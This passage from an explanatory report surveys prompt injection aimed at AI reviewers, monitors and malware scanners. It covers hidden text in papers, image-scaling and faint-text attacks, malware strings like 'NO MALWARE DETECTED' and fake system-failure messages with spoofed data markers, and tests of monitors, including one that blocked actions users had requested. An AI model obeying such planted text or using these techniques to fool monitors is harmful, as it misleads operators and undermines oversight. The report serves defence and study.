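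Under a neutral prompt, the hidden text raised recommendations to accept from 0% to nearly 100% for all three models. Gemini's average score rose from 2.50 to the maximum of 5. The share of reviews that found every planted flaw fell from 18.9% to 8.5%, and for flaws in the methods it fell from 56.3% to 25.6%. Some reviews identified a flaw but still recommended acceptance, a contradiction that a human auditor who reads only the verdict would miss. The study covers a single paper and three small or older models, so its exact percentages are a weak guide to other material.

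Asking for a stricter review gave little protection. Two of the three models Choi and colleagues tested still recommended acceptance every time under a strict prompt. The third almost never did, but it recommended minor revisions for every manuscript and raised its scores. But Lin found that hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked a chatbot for a negative review or for critical comments. The two results may be compatible, because a request for criticism alone produces no overall verdict for the hidden text to change.

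How familiar the wording is also seems to matter. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, describes a small test by the Dutch news agency HOP. ChatGPT recognised one of the affected preprints and called its hidden text an integrity violation. After the testers slightly reworded the instruction, ChatGPT recommended a strong accept and mentioned no concerns. One informal trial proves little, but it fits the evidence that models resist known attacks better than newly phrased ones.

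Newer models can still be fooled this way. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (May 2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues tested their altered font on 898 papers and 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They measured the effect only on papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10, so that scores had room to rise. The hidden instruction raised a substantial fraction of these papers to an acceptance-level score. The effect differed sharply between model families, so an operator has to test the specific model it uses.

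### How conferences and journals responded

On 11 July 2025, days after the Nikkei report, ICML added a statement to its *Publication Ethics* page saying that it is scientific misconduct to submit a paper with a hidden prompt meant to win a favourable review. The organisers had found a handful of cases among the papers they had already accepted. They did not reject these papers, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel, but they reported the cases to ICML's board and oversight committee.

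The rules for 2026 are harsher. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection and allows the organisers to reject all of an author's submissions for it, even if some co-authors didn't know. NeurIPS (2026), another large machine learning conference, prohibits it in its handbook, and ICLR 2026 classes it as research misconduct. An author interviewed by the Blog of the APA had a submission rejected after a check for it, so at least one conference was checking files by the autumn of 2025.

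Journals have no common position. The publisher policies Lin compared in July 2025 dealt mainly with reviewers' use of AI. Elsevier banned it, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. Lin considers a general ban unrealistic and points to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose 2026 conference gave every paper an official AI review alongside the human ones. These AI reviews contain no scores, which would be the easiest part for a hidden instruction to change.

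ICML's organisers also started hiding text. For 2026, they assigned some reviewers, with their agreement, to a policy that banned AI models entirely. They then put a hidden instruction in every submitted PDF for any AI model to include two specific phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew each pair at random from a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, so the chance of picking a given pair was below one in ten billion. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text.

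The method caught 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. ICML deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers connected with the offenders, under a rule that requires some authors to review in return for submitting. Agarwal and colleagues estimate the probability of at least one false match among the reviews covered by the ban at 0.0001. They think they caught only the most careless cases, because the method was public for almost the entire review period and reviewers could remove the hidden text or edit the output.

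Hundreds of people uploaded a PDF to an AI tool of their choice, and the tool followed an instruction that they had not noticed. This is the strongest evidence that hidden text in documents works outside a laboratory. In the organisers' earlier trials, most leading models had complied more than 80% of the time. However, the request was harmless, and adding two phrases to a review is a much smaller step than reversing its conclusion. Nobody knows how many AI-written reviews left the phrases out.

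### Setting a trap or seeking a better score

Several 2025 preprint authors claimed they were trying to catch reviewers who broke the rules, as ICML later did. The author interviewed by the Blog of the APA compared it to putting hot sauce in your own lunch to catch the colleague who steals it, since it harms only people who cheat. The author had earlier had a paper rejected, probably because of an AI-written review, and the editors had not stepped in.

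ICML answered by comparing the practice to bribery, since an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty of misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. Lin adds that a real trap would use a neutral instruction, such as a request to review some other paper, while the preprints consistently asked for something that helped their authors. In the first version of the article, Lin called the defence "Schrödinger's misconduct", because authors get a good review if the text stays hidden and can call it a test if somebody finds it. That version classed the practice as research misconduct. The later version, published in Communications of the ACM in July 2026, calls it a "questionable research practice", a milder category that doesn't require proof of intent.

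The instructions in the preprints were also bad traps, because a glowing review does not show that a machine wrote it. The author would have gained a better score without learning whether the reviewer had used a model. The hot-sauce author replied that an obviously odd instruction would be useless too, because the reviewer would notice the result and work around it. ICML's pairs of phrases avoid that problem because they are inconspicuous. They also give the organisers something to check and don't favour any paper.

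Even a neutral trap can hurt innocent people. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that NeurIPS used the same method in 2026. The computer scientist Sören Auer sometimes converts papers to Word to review them, which made some of the hidden text visible. Auer assumed the authors had planted it and at first rejected the paper, then withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second one. NeurIPS says it tells reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the paper, but this helps only reviewers who ask. Auer also objects that such traps treat reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reports overwhelming support from researchers who were tired of pasted AI reviews.

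The two practices differ in who benefits and in whether the result is evidence of anything, but a monitor can't reliably tell them apart because it receives only the text, not the identity or motive of whoever hid it. ICML's trap also depends on the same weakness that the preprint authors tried to exploit, so it would stop working on models that ignored instructions in a document. The safest behaviour for a monitor is to follow neither kind of hidden text and report both, leaving a person to find out who put it there. Automatic rejection would be a mistake, because a filter that blocked every PDF with a hidden instruction at ICML 2026 would have blocked every paper the organisers had marked.

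## Can words inside an image instruct a monitor?

Words in a picture can instruct a monitor if the monitor is a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. It can read the words, and it receives them in the same input sequence as its operator's instructions. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) calls this visual prompt injection. A filter that checks only text will miss the words because an image file stores them as colours, not letters.

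### From pixels to a shared context

A digital picture is a grid of pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, usually from 0 to 255, for its red, green and blue light. Software normally resizes the picture to dimensions the model accepts, and the model then divides it into small squares called patches. If the resized picture is 336 pixels on each side and each patch is 14, there are 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all. Each patch contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers.

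In a common design, a vision encoder turns each patch into a new list of numbers, called a vector. It also combines information across patches, so the vector for half a letter can reflect the rest of the word. Another component converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for text tokens, and the model processes the image vectors and text tokens together in one context. The software never has to write the words out as characters, so a filter that searches for suspicious phrases or lists code points has no characters from the image to examine.

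Some systems use optical character recognition (OCR) instead, which turns the letters in a picture into ordinary text. A text filter can check the result only if it runs after OCR.

Reading screenshots protects a monitor from much of the hidden text in web pages and documents. Tag characters, type of size zero and text positioned outside the window don't appear in a screenshot, and white letters on a perfectly white background look identical to the background. A monitor that received only a screenshot of the military-glasses advertisement would not have seen most of the scammer's hidden copies, but it would still be exposed to anything that changes the pixels.

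### Plainly legible words

In 2021, OpenAI researchers found that a written label could mislead CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The researchers called this a typographic attack. They also found units inside the model that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which helps explain why the label could change the classification.

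CLIP could only mislabel the apple, because it was not built to follow instructions. Once developers connected image encoders to language models, a sentence in a picture could also act as an instruction. Zhu (2025) tested this in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, mainly on Llava-Next-72B, a large open model. Writing text into the image misled large models more effectively than calculating subtle pixel changes from a model's internals, and it took far less computing power. Zhu also notes that safety tools for images lag behind those for text.

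Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked AI agents. In eight of the 41 scenarios, the agents worked through screenshots. They handled content moderation dashboards, booking systems and approval workflows, while the attacker controlled an element such as a sidebar or an advertisement. A person supervising a moderation queue would have little reason to read an advertisement beside it, but every screenshot would include the advertisement.

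### Words too faint to notice

In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that an attacker could also hide words in an image from someone looking straight at it. Their attack targeted Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, whose assistant answers questions about screenshots. They put instructions in faint light blue text on a yellow background. When the user took a screenshot, the assistant read the text and treated it as commands, which could direct it to use its browser tools maliciously.

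Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet used OCR but could not confirm it, because the browser is not open source. According to their account, Comet passed the extracted text to the language model without separating it from the user's question. Sanitising the page's text would not have helped, because the words came from the image. The post shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it works.

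A model can read text too faint for a person to notice because it receives the image as numbers. If the background has a brightness of 250 and the letters 244, a person may see a blank area, while the model still receives two different values. Resizing or compressing the image can remove that difference, which makes the text unreadable to the model too.

Instead of drawing letters, attackers can also add a pattern of noise to an image, calculated to push the model towards a chosen output. This has worked poorly for delivering a particular instruction. *VisInject* (2026) compared 6,615 pairs of responses to clean and altered images, and an AI judge found the intended content fully or partly present in only 19, about 0.3%. Every confirmed case involved a screenshot whose subject already suited the planted content. In one, a small model was asked to extract everything from a picture of a code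 editor, and its answer included the attacker's web address. For now, written words seem a more practical threat to a monitor than noise.

### Words that appear after resizing

A person and a model can also receive different pictures from the same file. Suppose software shrinks an image from 4,000 pixels on each side to 1,000. Each pixel in the smaller copy then represents a 4 × 4 block of 16 pixels in the original.

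The simplest method, nearest-neighbour sampling, keeps only one pixel from each block. If fifteen pixels in a block have a brightness of 200 and the sampled one has 40, the model's copy gets 40, which is nearly black. A person looking at the original sees something close to the block's average, (15 × 200 + 40) ÷ 16 = 190, which is light grey. When enough blocks differ like this, the smaller copy can contain words that nobody would notice in the original.

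Other methods calculate an average but give some pixels more weight than others. In this simplified example, the software reduces a row of four pixels to one, and the weights are 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%:

| Brightness of the four pixels | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 20, 20, 100 | 60 | 36 |
| 20, 100, 100, 20 | 60 | 84 |

At a normal viewing distance, the two rows would look similar because fine detail blends together, but after resizing, one is more than twice as bright as the other.

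TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware* traces the idea to a 2020 paper from TU Braunschweig in Germany. Early attacks targeted image-recognition systems that required a fixed picture size. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, a 2025 post by the security company Trail of Bits, applied the idea to prompt injection. Many newer models accept images of various sizes, but products that use them often still shrink large uploads.

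In the main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The resized copy contained instructions, and the assistant sent the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The leak also depended on the assistant's permissions, because the researchers had connected it to an outside service with a default setup that approved every tool call without asking the user.

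Trail of Bits also made the method work on Google Assistant on an Android phone, Gemini's web interface and several other products. Vertex AI Studio showed users the full-size original while the model worked from the smaller copy. Even a careful user would have checked the wrong image, so Trail of Bits recommends showing users a preview of the model's copy.

The attack has to match the software that does the resizing. Different libraries implement the same resizing method with different weights and alignment, so Trail of Bits had to work out what each product used before choosing an image. This hinders an outsider attacking an unfamiliar monitor, but much less if the monitor uses a standard library with its default settings.

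### A monitor that watches the screen

A computer-using agent takes a screenshot, chooses where to click or what to type, and then takes another screenshot. Its monitor might receive the same screenshots, smaller copies of them, or only a written record of the agent's actions. The written record alone could show that the agent clicked on a certain point but not that the button there said "Delete all".

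Shrinking an image can make its text unreadable to a monitor even without a resizing attack. Suppose a screenshot is 2,560 pixels wide, and the agent receives it at half that width while the monitor receives it at a quarter to save money. Letters 12 pixels high shrink to 6 for the agent and 3 for the monitor, so the agent may be able to read a small-print instruction that the monitor can't. A person who later opens the original can read the instruction easily and may not understand why the monitor missed it.

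The mismatch could also help an attacker who wants to influence only the monitor. Words that appear only at the monitor's image size would not affect the agent, whose behaviour would look normal up to the action the attacker wanted approved. Trail of Bits did not test this arrangement, but the same arithmetic applies to any two systems that resize an image differently. An operator investigating an incident therefore needs the exact image the monitor received, along with the original.

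### Screenshots compared with text

Developers now publish separate attack figures for agents that work through screens and agents that receive text. In February 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding environment, while a single attempt through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6%.

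Later results are much less consistent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, both report tests with Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. Shade refines its attacks by trial and error and gets 200 attempts at each scenario. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded against models using extended reasoning, without protections specific to prompt injection:

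| Model | Source | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June card | 7.03% | 7.14% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June card | 0.45% | 0.82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | September card | 0.3% | 2.25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September card | 2.68% | 0.18% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September card | 9.26% | 0.07% |

Fable 5.1's coding figure, which looks far worse than its screenshot figure, mostly describes an older model, Opus 4.8. A separate safeguard redirects requests that look like hacking to Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests in the coding test. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The same safeguard redirected 57% of Opus 5's coding requests.

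Sonnet 5's coding result is easier to interpret because none of its requests went to another model. Sonnet 5 did worse with screenshots than with coding, but the attacker's strength made a bigger difference than the channel. When Gray Swan ran a stronger version of Shade on the same coding scenarios, the attack success rate against Sonnet 5 rose from 0.3% to 19.47%.

The September card also includes a fixed set of attacks, many of them from public competitions like the one Dziemian and colleagues ran. With 15 tries, attackers had a 4.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 through a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with text tools. The success rate was about the same whichever model answered, so redirected requests don't explain this gap. But the comparison is based on only five successful attacks in roughly 7,100 runs, so it is weak evidence about how much riskier screenshots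 are.

Browser test results are even harder to attribute to either images or text alone. In the June card, 29.7% of attempted browser attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded without safeguards, compared with 0.82% in the other computer-use test. Both tests involve a screen, but the browser attacks came from professional testers and could reach the model through screenshots or the page's text. Updated safeguards reduced the browser figure to zero.

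In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, tested attacks in two kinds of task: those where tools returned text and those where the agent used a browser through screenshots. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that attacks on OpenAI's models succeeded more often in the browser tasks. With auto mode on, which adds automated checks to Claude's work, the newer Claude models resisted every attack in both kinds of task. Trajectory Labs gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the same custom browser connection, so the results don't reflect any protections in the companies' own browser extensions.

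None of these tests isolates the effect of the image, because none puts the same sentence into the same task both as text and as pixels. The coding and screen scenarios differ in their tasks, tools and possible harms, and attackers have had more practice with text. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) found existing visual attacks substantially less effective at making models do serious harm when the attacker could not inspect the model's internals. It then introduced a visual attack that worked on leading commercial models, so the earlier attacks failed partly because they were weak.

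The same work found that words in an image could make a text injection succeed when the text alone had failed. If a monitor reads both a transcript and screenshots, its operator could test each channel separately, find both acceptable, and still miss an attack that combines them.

### Tests of monitors themselves

Of the work on images described here, only *Beyond the Verdict* (Lee and Choi, 2026) puts vision-language models in a monitor's position. The competition results and the figures from Anthropic, Gray Swan and Trajectory Labs all count harmful actions by agents, and Brave and Trail of Bits attacked assistants. In *Beyond the Verdict*, each model received a user's instruction and a screenshot from a web task, and had to judge whether text on the screen conflicted with the instruction. The benchmark contains 9,954 such pairs and records exactly where the relevant text is on the screen.

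Lee and Choi used those locations to check whether correct alarms had the right basis, counting the attacks that each model both detected and located correctly. Two of the six models were almost equally good at separating attacks from harmless screens, but one scored nine times as high as the other on this stricter count. An operator comparing only their verdicts would have missed this difference. The lower-scoring model may have been reacting to something else in the picture. If so, its accuracy could fall on screens without that cue.

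Lee and Choi then kept the screenshot but changed the user's instruction so that it endorsed the command on the screen. The command was no longer an attack, so a good monitor should have changed its answer. GPT-5.6-luna did so in 99.9% of cases, but Qwen3-VL-32B, the best of the open-weight models at locating the text, did so in only 58.7%. Such a monitor would block many actions that the user had requested, because it reacts to text that looks like a command without properly checking it against the task.

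This is direct evidence about how well monitors detect instructions aimed at an agent. The agent results also make it plausible that words addressed to the monitor, such as a fake notice that a reviewer has already approved the screen, could turn a "block" into an "allow", but they don't measure how often that would happen.

Operators can borrow Lee and Choi's method by making the monitor mark the text behind each alarm, so that a person can check that part of the screenshot. This helps with false alarms and lucky guesses, but not when the monitor wrongly passes a screen, because there is no alarm to check.

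## What happens when a malicious file addresses the AI that inspects it?

Malware authors who address text to AI analysts usually try to get a clean verdict or to stop the inspection before it reaches one. Fetterman calls such techniques AI-analysis evasion. Security companies have reported a series of these files since June 2025, but none of their reports showed that a planted request for a clean verdict had fooled a working scanner. In 2026 more authors tried to stop the inspection, and when one company tested such a file, the file made some leading models refuse to answer. All these authors used ordinary readable text, with no invisible characters or altered images.

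### Skynet's request for a clean verdict

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus products. The program's author had apparently named it Skynet. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes English text in the code that told any AI model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED".

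Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis. Check Point also has a system in which a model works with other software to take programs apart. According to Check Point's *AI Evasion* (2025), that model classified the file as malicious and wrote that it "attempts a prompt injection attack".

Skynet was a weak test of the idea. The passage was badly spelled and used the best-known injection phrase, and Check Point thought the injection had probably not come close to working. The program looked unfinished because it printed the data it collected to the screen instead of sending it to anyone. Check Point did not attribute it to any group and could only guess at the motive, which might have been curiosity.

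Check Point advised preparing for many more attempts. After security companies introduced sandboxes, isolated environments for running suspicious programs, malware authors developed hundreds of ways to detect or escape them. Check Point was also concerned about setups where the model decides the final verdict and can run commands on the analyst's computer, because a successful injection there could do more than produce a wrong verdict.

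### Text that anyone could read

Koi Security found a similar passage in a package on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. The package imitated a popular tool for checking code. When a developer installed the package, it copied the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys, and sent them to the attacker. One line stored a sentence saying that the code was legitimate and that the reader should forget everything else. The rest of the program never used that sentence.

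Anyone who opened the file could have read the sentence, but developers rarely open the files of the packages they install. Running the program would not reveal it either, because unused strings and comments do not affect what a program does. But an AI scanner receives all of the source code as text, which makes unused strings and comments a hidden channel even though nobody has disguised them.

Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security, points out that comments are only one place where an attacker can put text for the model to read. Code that never runs can also hold it, as can variable names, which the computer treats as labels. A scanner that deleted every comment before passing code to a model would still pass on the rest.

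Koi did not know whether the sentence had fooled any security tool. The Hacker News (2025) counted 18,988 downloads by December 2025, but these are more simply explained by npm leaving the package up after a project that monitors public packages flagged one version as malicious in February 2024. The attacker kept publishing new versions, and the vulnerability databases listed only the flagged one. Koi traced the package no further than the publisher's username, "hamburgerisland". It recommends watching what packages do and looking for attempts to manipulate scanners. Its own product does both, and its report invites readers to book a demonstration.

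### Hades

Shai-Hulud is a family of malware that steals software developers' credentials, and several versions use the stolen credentials to publish infected copies of the developers' own packages. In June 2026 a branch called Hades appeared on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. The Hacker News (2026) reported 37 infected files across 19 packages in the first batch. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* reported 23 more package versions soon afterwards.

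The main malicious file started with a long passage in plain English, followed by scrambled code. Socket and StepSecurity, two companies that sell protection against this kind of attack, described the passage differently. StepSecurity, in an analysis quoted in Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026), said it contained a request to declare the file clean. Socket found the weapons text that Schneier on Security later wrote about and, according to SC Media, thought the attacker had probably included it to provoke a refusal.

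The companies may have been describing different parts of the same passage or two variants of it. Their findings cover some of the same package versions, including a version of the graph-learning package embiggen. An attacker has good reason to try both methods, since a model that ignores the request for a clean verdict may still refuse to discuss weapons.

Socket linked Hades to the earlier Shai-Hulud attacks because the methods were so similar. Zscaler attributes the earlier waves to a group called TeamPCP with high confidence, but is less certain about anything after 12 May 2026, when the group published the worm's complete source code for anyone to reuse. The group also reportedly offered a $1,000 prize for the largest attack built from the code.

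After the leak, OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* described another text aimed at an AI analyst, an "Anthropic Magic String" meant to stop Claude Code from analysing the material around it. OX found the string in a GitHub account that also held a modified copy of the leaked worm. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, later wrote that the leaked code itself had carried the string, which OX had not reported. OX suspected that the account's owner belonged to TeamPCP, partly because both used a cat theme, but said it could not be sure.

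Neither Socket nor StepSecurity showed that the Hades passage got malware past a scanner. Socket called it "not a magical bypass", because software that searches for known patterns or analyses a program's structure does not follow English instructions. Socket's report also includes an analysis by its own AI scanner, but the package it analysed did not contain the file with the injected text, so the analysis did not test whether the scanner could resist that text.

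In a related case, an attacker twice tried to add a Shai-Hulud variant to GPT Pilot, an open-source AI tool for developers. According to StepSecurity, a code formatter called ruff, which doesn't use AI, stopped the malicious file both times because the file's layout broke the project's style rules.

According to The Hacker News, Hades can also alter project folders so that the malware runs when someone opens them in certain code editors or analyses them with an AI assistant. A developer who opened such a folder to ask an assistant whether it was safe could start the malware before getting an answer.

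Socket advises possible victims to look for the malware's startup files and replace any credentials it may have stolen. Zscaler recommends keeping package contents separate from the AI scanner's instructions and running further checks on any file that the scanner refuses to analyse.

### Stopping the verdict

A request for a clean verdict works only if the model contradicts the evidence in the rest of the file. An attacker who uses text about weapons doesn't have to convince anyone that the malware is harmless, because the text only has to trigger a safety system that the developer deliberately installed.

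Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, tested this with a real Shai-Hulud file. Cohen works for JFrog, which sells software for managing and scanning packages. The file opened with text resembling classified documents about weapon systems, followed by scrambled code that would run when a developer installed the package. Cohen gave the same file to several models in the ways that people normally use them:

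| Model | How Cohen used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every method tried, including the chatbot and Claude Code | Refused |
| Gemini | Developer connection (API) | Refused |
| Gemini | Chatbot | Detected the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | Not listed separately for each model | Detected the malware |

Cohen attributes the refusals to guardrails, safety filters that check a model's input and output and can replace its answer. As some of the answers appeared, Cohen saw the model correctly point out the scrambled code and even the planted text before the guardrail replaced its analysis with a refusal. A model better at recognising malware would not have helped, because the filter acted on its answer afterwards.

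If a scanner submits the whole file at once, the guardrail can react to the weapons text wherever it is. Putting the text first helps the attacker mainly when an agent reads the file in pieces, because the agent may stop before it reaches any code.

The test is good evidence that real malware can make a model refuse, but Cohen doesn't give the number of attempts or the exact model versions, and warns that results will change as companies adjust their guardrails. Cohen also didn't show that a deployed scanner let the file through. Whether one would depends on whether its operator treats a missing verdict as a failed check. Estimating how often planted text changes a result requires a controlled experiment, such as the one the internet company Cloudflare ran on comments it had found. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* mentions a user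 whose chat with Anthropic's Fable model stopped when it tried to scan a Hades file, but calls this evidence "by no means scientific".

Cohen recommends presenting the file to the model as data to analyse, never counting a refusal as a pass, and keeping checks that don't involve AI. This package was supposed to contain only type definitions, which describe code and don't need to run anything. An installation script in such a package is suspicious whatever a model concludes.

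Cohen also recommends treating any attempt to manipulate the scanner as a warning sign. A legitimate package has little reason to contain text written for that purpose, and the models that completed the analysis reported the text along with the malicious code. Planting it is therefore risky for the attacker, and it helps only if enough scanners fail and their operators let the file through.

### Gaslight's fake system failures

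SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes malware that tries to stop an AI from analyzing it without mentioning any forbidden subject. Gaslight runs on Apple computers and can steal browser data and saved passwords and give the attacker remote control. It contains 38 fake system messages, totaling 3.5 KB of text. They report expired access tokens, insufficient memory, a full disk and repeated failures, and some warn about supposed security flaws. SentinelLABS believes that the malware's author wanted an AI agent to abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

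The messages average about 90 characters, roughly the length of a line in a log. An agent that takes programs apart regularly gets real messages of this kind, because its tools fail and its disk may fill up. A report of a full disk therefore doesn't look out of place, as a sentence insisting that the file is safe would.

The author also copied the format that analysis software might use. Such software usually puts text from the suspicious file between markers that show the model where the evidence begins and ends, but the markers are only text. If the file contains a copy of the closing marker followed by a message about a full disk, the model may take the copy as the end of the evidence and treat the message as a report from the analysis software.

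Gaslight's messages use fake data markers and the formatting that often surrounds a block of code in a prompt. A model that accepts these messages as real may conclude that its tools have stopped working and respond as its operator would want in that situation, without recognizing that it is obeying the file. Its report could also mislead the operator, who would see a technical fault and have no particular reason to suspect an attack.

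SentinelLABS has high confidence that Gaslight belongs to a group of malware aligned with North Korea. Apple's built-in malware scanner detects the file with a rule from a family that SentinelLABS associates with North Korean activity. SentinelLABS examined the program without running it and did not report testing its fake messages on a model. VirusTotal's static engines, which judge a file without running it, had not detected Gaslight by 23 June, but nothing suggests that the fake messages were the reason.

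SentinelLABS advises developers of analysis tools to treat everything in a sample as hostile input, never as instructions, and to be ready to withhold some content from the model. Withholding it would stop the messages from working, but could also remove evidence needed for the analysis.

### GuardBreaker

In the GuardBreaker case, which ESET reported at the end of August, attackers used the refusal method against a target in Ukraine. They put a request for help building a nuclear weapon in a comment in a short script. The script installed MATCHBOIL, a program that downloads more malware. ESET attributed the attack to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that it says is the only one using MATCHBOIL.

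ESET takes the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 expected the target's defences to include an AI system. The group had prepared for human analysts in other recent attacks by having its malware check whether common analysis tools were running. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, so the attackers may have included it without knowing anything about the target's scanner. ESET did not show that the comment had stopped a scanner.

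ESET recommends that organisations find out what each AI tool inspects, how much its answer counts in the final decision and what happens when it refuses. It advises comparing results from several models and other detection methods. Cohen's test supports comparing models, because the same file made some refuse and others raise an alarm. ESET also recommends managed detection and response, a service it sells.

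### Attempts reported as successes

Most public information about these cases comes from companies that sell security products. They benefit when customers worry about a new threat, and a discovery by a company's own scanner also advertises the scanner. Their reports are still useful. Check Point said that Skynet's injection had failed, and Koi admitted that it did not know whether its example had worked.

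The number of these files found is not evidence that the method works, because malware authors can keep adding instructions to AI scanners without knowing whether any scanner obeys them. The known failures don't prove that it never works either, because researchers can describe only the files that somebody caught, and those might not include a file that passed every scanner.

News coverage sometimes leaves out this uncertainty. CSO Online (2026) listed hijacking AI analysis systems among the things Hades could do. The headline *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) is ambiguous, since "to evade" could describe either the purpose of the prompt injection or its result.

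An AI-generated entry in an OECD database, *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis*, states that Gaslight makes AI agents misinterpret or abandon their analysis. For that reason, it classifies the case as an incident that contributed to harm rather than a potential risk. But SentinelLABS had found the messages in the program without showing that they misled any agent.

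## How often do planted comments change a code reviewer's verdict?

In two controlled experiments from early 2026, planted comments written in advance had little effect on the average AI code reviewer, although they seem to have misled one model badly. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) reports that attackers who could adapt their comments got past four vulnerability detectors in over 90% of the cases those detectors had caught before, while a fixed comment mostly failed.

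### One hundred flawed programs

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, wrote 100 short programs: 50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java. Most were 15 to 60 lines long, and each contained one known vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Thornton then made up to eight versions of each program, changing only the comments:

| Comments | Programs |
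|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Accurate, with warnings about the flaw | 100 |
| Neutral descriptions of what the code does | 100 |
| Subtly wrong descriptions | 100 |
| Adversarial claims, such as an earlier security approval | 100 |
| Detailed fake review records | 30 |
| Long comments on harmless code, brief dismissals beside the flaw | 30 |
| False safety arguments that cite real standards | 30 |

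Five commercial and three open models reviewed the programs, for a total of 9,366 evaluations. The open models received only the versions without comments and the versions with adversarial comments. A script counted a flaw as detected if the reply contained any keyword Thornton had listed for that flaw.

The main comparison is between those two versions. The adversarial comments changed the false-negative rate, the share of dangerous items that a monitor lets through, by between −5 and +4 percentage points, depending on the model. None of the changes was statistically significant.

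| Model | Detection, no comments | Detection, adversarial comments | Detections lost | Detections gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
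| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

The more elaborate comments were no better at misleading the models. When Thornton compared the same programs with and without them, detection rates were almost the same. Detection had first appeared 2 to 11 points higher with these comments, mostly because Thornton added them only to the first 30 programs, which included no Java and were easier. Without any comments, the models caught 98% of the flaws in those 30 programs and 90.5% in the other 70.

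### What the paired test can and cannot rule out

Thornton used McNemar's exact test, which compares a model's results on the same programs with and without the comments. The test uses only the programs where the result changed, because a flaw caught in both versions or missed in both provides no evidence about the comments' effect. If the comments had no effect, a lost detection should be as likely as a gained one.

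Of DeepSeek Chat's six changes, one was a loss and five were gains. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur 22% of the time (14 of 64 possible outcomes), which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that the comments had no effect, because the test can't detect small effects when so few verdicts change. Even if a model lost five detections and gained none, a result that lopsided would occur by chance 6.25% of the time, so the model would have to lose at least six to reach significance at the 5% level. If adversarial comments made a model miss five more flaws in every hundred and never helped it find one, an experiment with 100 programs would produce six or more losses only about 38% of the time. Thornton considers an effect of that size large enough to matter in practice.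 For a ten-point effect, the figure is about 94%. Thornton gives higher estimates, but they assume that the expected number of losses is certain to occur.

Across the eight models, detection changed from yes to no 48 times and from no to yes 53 times. These totals are more reassuring than any single row, since they show no sign of a general shift in the attacker's favour.

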